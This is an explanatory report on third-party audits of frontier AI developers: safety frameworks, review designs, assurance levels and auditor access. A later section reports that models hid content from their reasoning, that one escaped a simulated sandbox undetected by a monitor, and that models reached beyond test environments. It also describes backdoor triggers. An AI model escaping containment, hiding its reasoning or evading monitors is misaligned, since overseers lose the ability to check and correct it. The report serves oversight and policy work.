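# Independent audits of frontier AI companies, and review of one company's safety plans by another

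## What it means to audit an AI developer

In an audit of an AI developer, independent people from outside the company check whether its claims about safety are true and whether it does what it has promised. They work from stated criteria and from information that the company has not published, such as test results, internal records and interviews with staff. The audits discussed here are of frontier developers, which build general-purpose AI systems at or near the best current level. Examples are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for such audits, limits the category to developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art on broad tests of capability. This excludes firms that only build products on another company's model.

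### One claim and the paperwork around it

Suppose a developer announces that its new model (the trained program at the core of a system such as ChatGPT) cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Most of the documents an auditor handles stem from claims like this one.

The developer's safety framework comes first. It is a published plan that states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what protections it will then apply. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas for risks of severe harm, including biological and chemical capability. Anthropic has had an equivalent since September 2023. It calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, voluntary. So the developer in the example wrote the rules that its own claim must satisfy.

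Checking whether the claim is true requires an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually realistic one. The researchers randomly split 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on tasks that modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the leading AI models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

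A developer could quote that result in good faith, but so few people finished in either group that the comparison was largely inconclusive. When the researchers pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The effect was far larger on biology tasks done at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, and better than experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The two studies are compatible because the first tested hands-on work and the second tested answers to questions. The claim that a model "cannot help a novice" is too vague to be true or false until someone specifies the task, the comparison group and the version of the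 model.

The version tested matters because versions can differ in their safeguards, the measures that keep a system from causing harm. These measures are training the model to refuse, filtering questions and answers, monitoring users, and guarding the model's weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to run it without any filter. The models in the laboratory trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests, so the trial measured ability alone. The models in Zhang's study had safeguards, but about nine in ten participants still reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information.

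A developer can therefore defend its claim by arguing either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but safeguards block its use. OpenAI has had to move from the first argument to the second. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* said the company expected its coming models to reach the level it labels "High". *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), says OpenAI then placed ChatGPT Agent at that level as a precaution, because it saw a risk that the product could meaningfully help novices. Since then, OpenAI's defense has rested on its safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* makes the same distinction, separating Capabilities Reports, on whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, from Safeguards Reports, on the protections.

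Two more kinds of document combine the evidence. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much risk its current systems pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting. A safety case is a more strictly structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with named evidence for each claim. In the biology example, the top claim might be that releasing the model does not appreciably raise a novice's chance of success. Narrower claims would support it (the filters catch nearly all dangerous requests, nobody has found a reliable way round them, the weights are secure), each citing a test or a record. A critic can then challenge a specific step in the argument instead of disputing the conclusion in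 general.

### Why outsiders cannot simply read the results

A developer knows far more about its testing than anyone it is trying to convince. Its staff know how many evaluations they ran, which ones they left out of the published account, how hard the testers tried, and whether the model they tested is the one the company sells. Readers of the published results cannot tell whether the company "softened or withheld" bad news, as Brundage and colleagues put it.

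A developer that tests its own models also gains from a favourable result, since a finding of danger delays the launch and adds to its cost. The same paper describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early, and cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against letting manufacturers certify their own work. These incentives can matter even if nobody lies, because close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. In *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), Anthropic conceded that testing under frameworks like its own is insufficient because it relies on the decisions of single private companies. Buyers also cannot tell a careful developer that pays for real testing from a careless one that publishes the same assurance without it.

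Publishing the full record behind the biology claim would be reckless, because it would include the questions to which the model gave dangerous answers, the methods that got past the filters, and the developer's analysis of which routes to a weapon are most feasible. Developers already withhold some of this material for that reason. They also hold trade secrets and customers' data, and they may run internal systems that the public never uses. Developers surely invoke confidentiality sometimes because it suits them, and Brundage and colleagues think they could and should publish more than they do. Even then, some material would have to stay private, and only a trusted reader could check it.

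Other industries face the same difficulty. Financial auditors read confidential records and publish a conclusion. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that people buying a vacuum cleaner similarly rely on independent laboratories that have tested the battery.

The analogy is limited because AI evaluation, unlike battery testing, is not a mature craft. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to measure. An auditor can tell outsiders more of what the developer knows, but cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. An honest audit of the biology claim might confirm that the developer ran its tests exactly as described, but leave the underlying question open.

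### Five kinds of outside check

People use "third-party assessment" for almost any examination by an outside body, and these examinations differ a good deal in who conducts them and what the examiners see.

| Kind of check | Who does it | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from public documents | Research and advocacy groups | Published frameworks and reports, products on public sale |
| Contracted test | A specialist firm or nonprofit that the developer engages | Usually the model's answers only, sometimes before release |
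| Government testing | A public institute | Models before release, sometimes with internal documents |
| Audit | An independent body working to stated criteria | Non-public records, systems and staff |
| Review by a rival | Another frontier developer | The other company's models, or its safety plans and the arguments behind them |

Someone rating a developer from public documents can establish that it has a framework covering biology and that it reports a relevant test, but not whether the test was good.

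Contractors can run their own tests. Anthropic, for instance, hired the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific to build evaluations. But most outside evaluators get only black-box access, so they can query the model and read its replies but not inspect its inner workings. Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators usually work under confidential contracts and that the developer can influence when the evaluation happens, what it covers and what gets published.

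Anthropic argued in 2024 that private testers can't properly test models on some questions about weapons, because doing so requires classified knowledge that only certain governments have. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outside scrutiny changes products, but it gives little indication of how many problems the testers missed.

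A rival developer has expertise that is hard to find elsewhere, because its staff have built similar filters and know where testers take shortcuts, but it also competes for the same customers. It can check another company's work through a cross-lab test, running its own evaluations on the other company's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's in 2025. It can also peer review the other company's safety plans by examining its framework, risk report or safety case.

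### The definition of a frontier AI audit

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their "systems and practices against relevant ...". Both are based on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

*Verification* means checking whether a specific claim is true. For example, an auditor might check whether the novice trial happened as the developer describes it and used the model that went on sale, or whether the filters block the share of requests that the developer reports. Verification covers claims about *security* as well as *safety* because anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without the filters.

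If auditors only verified claims, a company could pass by claiming very little, such as that it "thought about safety before deploying this system" (the paper's example). Auditors therefore also assess the company against *relevant standards*, which may be its own policies, the applicable law, or good practice in the industry. However, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that nobody had yet settled what a rigorous audit involves.

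*Systems and practices* extends the audit from the model to the company. A model may refuse every dangerous question in a test while engineers use an unfiltered version internally or an executive can overrule the safety team. The paper calls judging the whole by one component an "abstraction error" and recommends that auditors examine internal use, information security and how the company makes decisions.

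*Third-party* excludes the developer's own staff and, in the paper's fuller account, anyone under commercial or political influence. *Rigorous* means, among other things, that auditors can define their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company picked. *Deep* access can extend to the model's internals, training records and board minutes. The access is proportional to the confidence sought, which the paper grades in four AI Assurance Levels. *Secure* means that the arrangement protects trade secrets and hazardous details during the audit.

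Brundage and his co-authors write that auditing in their full sense did not exist at the end of 2025, although they count a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, among the first audits at the lowest level. They also have a stake in such audits. Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for them, and the co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that could conduct them. Kahn reported that AVERI itself does not intend to conduct audits.

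### From testing pledges to audit mandates

Outside checks began as promises in 2023, when seven companies pledged in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* to test their systems before release for risks including biosecurity, partly through independent experts. By March 2024 Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for widely deployed models. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external review of its risk reports. Three months later Illinois became the first US state to mandate annual independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, and CBS News' *OpenAI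 backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported OpenAI's support for a plan for compulsory reviews. Then, after disclosures that models had reached beyond their test environments, six companies signed a White House accord that includes external auditors, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December the six agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the month. The pledge is voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that it sets no date for the auditors to finish.

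Before the public can have more than the developer's word for the biology claim, someone must define "help" and decide how much of it is too much. The auditor then needs access to the evidence and must examine it in a way that could prove the developer wrong. The auditor also needs enough independence to report any fault it finds without fear of the consequences. The developer's obligations determine whether it can decline the audit or ignore the result. Finally, people who have seen none of the evidence must use the public report to decide how far to believe the auditor's conclusion.

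## What an audit is measured against, and how much confidence it can give

The obvious standard for auditing a developer is its own safety framework. In a compliance review, outsiders check whether the company did what it promised. In an adequacy review, they judge whether keeping those promises would hold the risk to a tolerable level. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and gives detailed guidance on reviewing compliance. Miles Brundage, a co-author of the paper, went on to lead the frontier auditing proposal quoted above.

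The six companies in the White House accord may hire their auditors before they agree on what the auditors will check. Stan reports that the minimum internal standards for the companies' safety controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

### Passing on compliance and failing on adequacy

Suppose the developer in the biology example has committed in its framework to test, before each release, whether the model gives novices "meaningful uplift" in making a biological weapon, meaning a real improvement on what they could do without the model. It has also committed to apply appropriate safeguards if the model does. Staff give the model a multiple-choice test in microbiology, decide that the score falls short of meaningful uplift, file a report and release the model.

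A compliance reviewer would pass a developer whose test, report and signature are all dated before the launch. An adequacy reviewer would fail the same developer if the test was a microbiology quiz, because a quiz reveals little about whether a novice could do the laboratory work, and nobody decided beforehand what score would count as meaningful. A company can also fail on compliance while its safeguards are adequate. If it has excellent filters but skipped a promised sign-off meeting, it has broken a commitment, though its product may be no more dangerous.

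*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies define their danger thresholds in terms as loose as "meaningful uplift". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, committed the company to an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It also let Anthropic consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, and OpenAI's framework has a comparable clause. A company that used such a clause to weaken its protections would still comply fully with its own framework.

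Companies can also change the standard they are audited against. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. The final framework, published that August, no longer contained them, so an auditor who read only that version would have had no threshold to check.

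The wording of a company's framework now has legal weight in California. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets companies design their own risk practices and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. To put the law into effect, the state still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks must be. A company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so precise promises give the state more to enforce. Unless California requires detail, companies could benefit from keeping their frameworks vague.

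### Scores for twelve published frameworks

A reviewer needs a benchmark from outside the company to judge whether its safety framework is adequate. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI adapted theirs from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 criteria under four equally weighted headings and scored the frameworks of twelve companies on each. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the matter, 50% if it covered it decently but with important gaps, and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two other researchers reviewed all the initial scores for consistency.

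The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion and combining those scores with the same weights. This is the score a hypothetical framework would get if it combined the strongest promises companies have already published.

| Part of the framework | Median of the twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, and who can object) | 20% | 75% |
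| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Companies could close much of the gap in governance by copying one another. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has a standing Safety Advisory Group, and Anthropic has an executive whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. Each of these has no equivalent in most of the twelve frameworks.

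Copying each other's best practices would help companies much less with risk analysis, where even the best practices score low. No framework sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that attempts to trick the model past its restrictions succeed less than 1% of the time. None states a maximum acceptable risk as a combination of probability and severity. All twelve companies also scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

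These scores measure only what companies have promised on paper. A company could earn a good mark for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold far too high, and one that did careful work without describing it could score badly. Companies also don't always keep their promises. xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the usual account of the model's testing, despite its commitment to share evaluation results.

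The ranking is also fragile. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it covered more than the frameworks. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score predates the new version of its policy published in February 2026. The broad gap between typical and best practice is a more reliable finding than any company's place in the table.

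### Turning vague promises into checks

A reviewer cannot find a company in breach of a provision that says only what the company "may" do. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with such language.

The method that takes the least work is to grade each commitment as written, on a scale such as compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Readers can easily match each grade to a commitment, but two competent reviewers could grade the same conduct differently.

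Alternatively, the company can translate its commitments into controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures. In a mock example, the objective is that a model's safety case stays accurate after release. Five controls support it:

- two named staff members monitor the safety case;
- the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting users' feedback;
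- the team reviews its account of the threats every quarter;
- the team meets to discuss the safety case after each release.

The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls for each objective and records whether the company has implemented them. This makes the answers much clearer, but all five controls could be in place while the safety case is wrong. The company, or a firm it hires, also writes the controls before the review begins and may include ones it already has. An auditor should therefore check whether the controls would achieve the objective, which reintroduces part of the adequacy question.

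The third method grades a process by its maturity on a five-level scale. For example, a company might promise to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds. At level one, it does little or no forecasting. At level three, a common target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the results in their decisions. At level five, its accuracy matches that of the best forecasters on measures the reviewer can recalculate. The method suits complicated processes, but Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company must define several levels when only one marks compliance.

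Sometimes a reviewer will have to report that there is too little information to tell whether the company complied, and identify the wording that needs to be more precise. The company can fix the problem lastingly by writing if-then commitments, which specify the conditions that trigger an action. The developer in the biology example might promise to withhold a model if novices using it succeed at a set of laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet.

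Even then, the evidence could be inconclusive. The plausible range in the laboratory trial described earlier ran from a hindrance to more than a doubling, so its result would not clearly show whether a twofold threshold had been met. A usable commitment must also specify what the company does in such cases.

### Six choices in designing a compliance review

Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six questions and suggest answers to each at three levels of ambition. The "Big Four" in their answers are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

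| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| What information do they use? | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Those, plus records of internal procedures and interviews with staff | All of that, plus observation of daily work, test results and technical systems |
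| How do they assess compliance? | Grade the framework's wording as it stands | Use a light set of controls | Use a detailed set of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The public learns the overall result; key parties get a summary | The public gets the summary; key parties get detailed results |
| What happens after a failure? | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
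| When do reviews happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The accounting firms appear in every column because they know how to run compliance reviews and handle secrets, though they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR understand the models but, when the paper appeared, had never conducted a compliance review. Pairing the two covers both weaknesses, but it makes the contract more complicated and leaves it less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

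The six answers also constrain one another. An evaluation firm adds little if the reviewers may read only organisation charts and board minutes. Reviewers will also struggle to test a set of controls without more detailed records showing whether anyone carried them out.

A minimalist review would give outsiders little assurance. An accounting firm would read high-level documents at a time the company picked, and the company would then announce that a review had happened. The reviewers could miss an outright breach because they would not see the logs or emails that recorded it. Homewood and colleagues think a leading company could achieve either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in its first review, so there is little excuse for stopping at the minimalist one.

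Interviews considerably improve the more ambitious version of an audit, because staff know where practice departs from the written procedure. But staff may keep quiet for fear of retaliation, or because a finding could delay a launch that would make them richer. Private interviews and whistleblower protections help with this.

Even the comprehensive version is fairly undemanding. The company defines the key areas itself, and the reviewers come once a year, so staff who know the date can tidy up beforehand. If model releases triggered the reviews instead, staff would be most careful when the risk was rising. Companies would probably resist this timing, because a bad result could delay the launch.

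### What outside testers contribute

Compliance reviewers mostly study a company's conduct and records, while other outsiders test the models themselves. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how the Forum's member companies use these outside testers. It identifies three functions of outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

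Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors may rerun its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. In the biology example, rerunning the microbiology quiz would reproduce the same reassuring score, but reviewing the method would expose the fault. In a nearly identical example, the Frontier Model Forum says assessors should ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to create a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. However, reviewing the method cannot catch mistakes that staff made while running the test.

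To test robustness, assessors may investigate the model however they think best or attack its safeguards as a criminal would. A successful attack is strong evidence that a safeguard fails, but an unsuccessful one is harder to interpret, because the result depends heavily on the testers' skill and time, and the most damaging methods of attack may be discovered only when many people have the product.

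Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff it lacks, as when a biosecurity specialist designs a test for it. This can improve the developer's work but does not independently check it, and the specialist would be a poor choice to audit the test later. Homewood and colleagues similarly warn that reviewers who sell a company other services, including model evaluations, may judge it too kindly.

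The Frontier Model Forum's account explicitly excludes auditing and regulatory compliance. The three functions it describes concern models, their safeguards and the arguments about them. Assessors could perform all three well without learning much about how the company as a whole behaves.

### How a correct finding can mislead

The frontier auditing proposal identifies four ways an auditor can be right about what they examined and still give readers a false picture of the company.

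The auditor may have examined the wrong system. Developers run many versions, including research models, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even if an audit correctly finds no problems with the flagship chatbot, that may be no evidence about the other versions.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may help a person who spreads the project over several, or who connects the model to software that carries out long chains of actions. Assessing a model alone can overstate the risk too, since strong controls around a model with alarming abilities may keep the actual risk low.

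A security audit may examine the wrong systems. A company can protect its public service well, with careful logins and monitoring for abuse, but leave the machines that store the model's weights exposed. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without facing the logins and monitoring that the auditor had approved.

Settings can also change after the test. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a developer's filter stops 99 of every 100 dangerous biology requests. In April, engineers leave the model unchanged but route a tenth of all requests through a cheaper filter that stops only 60 in 100. If a tenth of dangerous requests take that route too, the share that gets through rises from 1% to 4.9% (nine-tenths of 1% plus one-tenth of 40%). An attacker who discovers the weaker route can use it every time and get 40 in 100 requests answered. The March finding was accurate when it was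 made, but anyone who relies on it in May underestimates the average failure rate about fivefold and the failure rate against such an attacker fortyfold.

To catch this, the auditor must confirm that the tested settings match the ones customers use, and find out when those settings change. The proposal recommends checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they occur, and use automated tools to monitor settings and model behaviour continuously. The annual reviews in the table above would therefore be much better for checking a company's committees than for checking its filters.

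Under the proposal, auditors would also examine the company's computing hardware, because computing power that the company cannot account for may point to an undisclosed model. A narrower audit can still be useful if the auditors report what they had to assume about everything they did not examine.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade an audit by how much a reader must take on trust. They rely on a distinction from financial auditing between error (an honest mistake) and fraud (intentional deception). Auditors at the lower two levels can find errors and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate deception by the company. Audits at the upper two levels are also meant to detect deception.

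| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What auditors can and cannot rule out | Readiness, as estimated in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Auditors' own tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Can: dangers that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policies and documents. Cannot: any deliberate concealment | Achievable already |
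| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals (grey-box); unredacted safety cases, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Rerunning a sample of the developer's tests; extensive attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Can: negligence, cherry-picked results, practice that departs from policy in the areas examined. Cannot: sophisticated fraud, hidden training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
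| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything about all models (white-box); any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring; accounting for computing power; review of major decisions as they happen | Can: most concealment, undisclosed major training runs. Cannot: deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus physical facilities at short notice | Several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Can: deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs. Cannot: wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

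For the biology claim, an auditor at AAL-1, the level of METR's early reviews, could report finding no sign in a few weeks of testing that the product helps novices make weapons. The auditor would be taking the company's word that no version with fewer restrictions was in use. At AAL-2, the auditor could also rerun some of the company's biology tests and confirm that managers followed the release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor would expect to know about every version. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company is trying to cheat, and the proposal suggests that governments might need it to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

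The estimated dates look optimistic. The proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible when it was published. The period it gave for AAL-2 has passed, and Krywko wrote in September that AI systems were evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

A level describes confidence in a finding, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The scale doesn't assign probabilities to its levels. An AAL-3 conclusion is "highly likely to be true", but the auditor and the reader must decide how likely that is. The auditor must also judge how many of the developer's tests to rerun, whether those tests represent the rest, and which discrepancies are serious.

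Someone must also choose the level of assurance. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, perhaps those that have come within three months of the state of the art during the past year. It doesn't recommend going much further, because audits that give more confidence cost more. Its very rough estimates run from $300,000–$600,000 for an AAL-1 audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

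A higher assurance level also does not improve the standard that the auditor applies. If the company in the biology example persuaded its auditors to check only compliance, even an AAL-4 audit would establish almost beyond doubt that its staff had given the model a microbiology quiz, but not whether the quiz was an adequate test.

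## What auditors need to see, and how secrets are protected

Even auditors with a better standard than the microbiology quiz can apply it only to what the company lets them see. They can learn what the product does by querying it, what the model could do by getting deeper access to it, and how the company decided to release the product by reading records and interviewing staff.

Beyond black-box access, researchers distinguish grey-box access, which shows auditors some of a model's internals, from white-box access, which lets them inspect and modify all of it. They draw the boundary in different places. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat training the model further as grey-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, thought further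 training required white-box access or something very close to it. A list of what the auditors could do is therefore more informative than the label for their access.

### Querying the model

Auditors can start by sending questions to the product that customers use. This shows how the whole system behaves, including its filters. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats such access as the minimum for an audit because it gives concrete evidence about the specific system.

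In the biology example, the auditor would learn whether the product refuses a novice's questions about making a virus, but not what would happen if the novice got round the filters, because refusals can hide a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on how many questions a customer may send can leave the sample too small to support a conclusion. An auditor who has to wait for the public release also finds any danger too late to prevent it.

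To find out what the model can do, the auditor needs a version with the safeguards off. The developer can disable the filters and supply a "helpful-only" model, one that has not been trained to refuse. Its scores roughly show the worst case if every safeguard failed. Suppose the helpful-only model solves 60 of 100 laboratory problems and the product answers only two. The developer's claim that the product is safe then depends almost entirely on its safeguards, so the auditor should spend the remaining time attacking them. Developers can also share checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, so auditors can see when a dangerous ability emerged.

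A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can help explain a poor score. The model may have lacked the knowledge, misread the question or held back on purpose, and the final answer alone may not show which.

But chains of thought are becoming less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that let outsiders monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, gives the institute's figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes.

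Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. These tests do not show how often models hide their reasoning unprompted, but they mean that an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

Records of a model's actions are a poor substitute for records of its reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what a program can reach, while an automated monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

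Access to a model's output probabilities helps auditors measure how likely rare answers are. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token at each step. An auditor who sees only finished answers must ask the same question many times to estimate how often a dangerous one comes up. If a model gives a particular hazardous instruction once in 100,000 replies, a thousand samples will miss it 99% of the time. With the probabilities, the auditor can calculate the likelihood of that instruction directly by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works only for answers the auditor thought to check, and the same advice can be worded in many ways.

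### Changing the model and looking inside it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. It lets an auditor check whether the model has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. In the biology example, the auditor might train the model on several hundred solved laboratory problems and then test it on new ones. If its score rose sharply, the earlier tests probably understated what a determined user could get the model to do. Auditors who cannot fine-tune may conclude that a model lacks an ability when their prompts simply failed to bring it out.

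Fine-tuning a model is especially useful to auditors when customers can also fine-tune it or when its weights are public. It also approximates what a thief could do with stolen weights. The results can be ambiguous, because enough fine-tuning adds knowledge that the original model lacked.

Access to the weights also lets auditors study activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes a question, and gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. With gradients, an auditor can search for a failure by repeatedly changing the input in ways that make the failure more likely, instead of guessing at phrasings. Auditors can also alter the activations directly, or build a probe, a simple detector for internal patterns such as those associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues cite research on openly available models in which these methods helped uncover harmful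 behaviour that querying had missed.

A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, so an auditor who can only query the model has almost no chance of finding it. White-box methods, which examine the model's internals, improve the odds but don't guarantee success, because the methods themselves need to be validated. For example, someone still has to show that a probe meant to detect lying does so.

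### Records, people and time

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a model. Charnock and colleagues sort this information into four kinds and describe three levels of disclosure for each.

| Kind of information | Minimal | Substantial | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics left out; hazardous topics included | Share of hazardous material, and how much got past the developer's filters | Detailed breakdown; controlled searches of the data |
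| How the product runs | Its standing instructions and the tools it can use | Non-public settings and connections to other software | Design of the software that lets the model act as an agent |
| The developer's own tests | Yes-or-no statements about the results | Methods, sample sizes and margins of error | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | A list of measures and known weaknesses | Designs and error rates of the filters | Direct access to the filters and to the data behind the refusal training |

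For the biology claim, an auditor given a yes-or-no statement would learn that the developer's tests had found no meaningful uplift. A description of the methods would show that the test was a multiple-choice quiz. The full transcripts would also let the auditor check whether staff had marked the answers correctly.

Training records help auditors work out what a model may have learned and where to look for danger. They can also show whether the test questions were in the training data, in which case a good score may reflect memory instead of skill. Records of compute allocation show which jobs ran on the company's computers and for how long. To look for undisclosed models, auditors compare these records with the company's declared training runs and ask about any computer use that the declared runs don't explain. Brundage and colleagues warn that this is technically hard to do well, so less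 intensive audits will probably have to rely on what the company tells them.

Internal documents such as board minutes, decision logs and incident reports can show whether safety evidence affected the company's decisions. A thorough biology test is of little use if managers approved the launch before the results came in, and an auditor could easily miss this without dated records.

Interviews can fill gaps in the paperwork. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors interview executives, board members and the employees who run each process. They would also let auditors attend meetings, have casual conversations and follow one piece of work from start to finish. In the biology example, an auditor could watch the engineer who ran the quiz run it again. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable,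 as financial auditors do. Otherwise the company could gain by withholding its worst evidence.

Audits take time. In December 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, both since renamed, published their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The version of o1 they received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adjust their prompts and add ways for it to recover from errors. They cautioned that a version better optimised for using tools might score higher on many of the tests, and that more time and resources could have broadened their findings.

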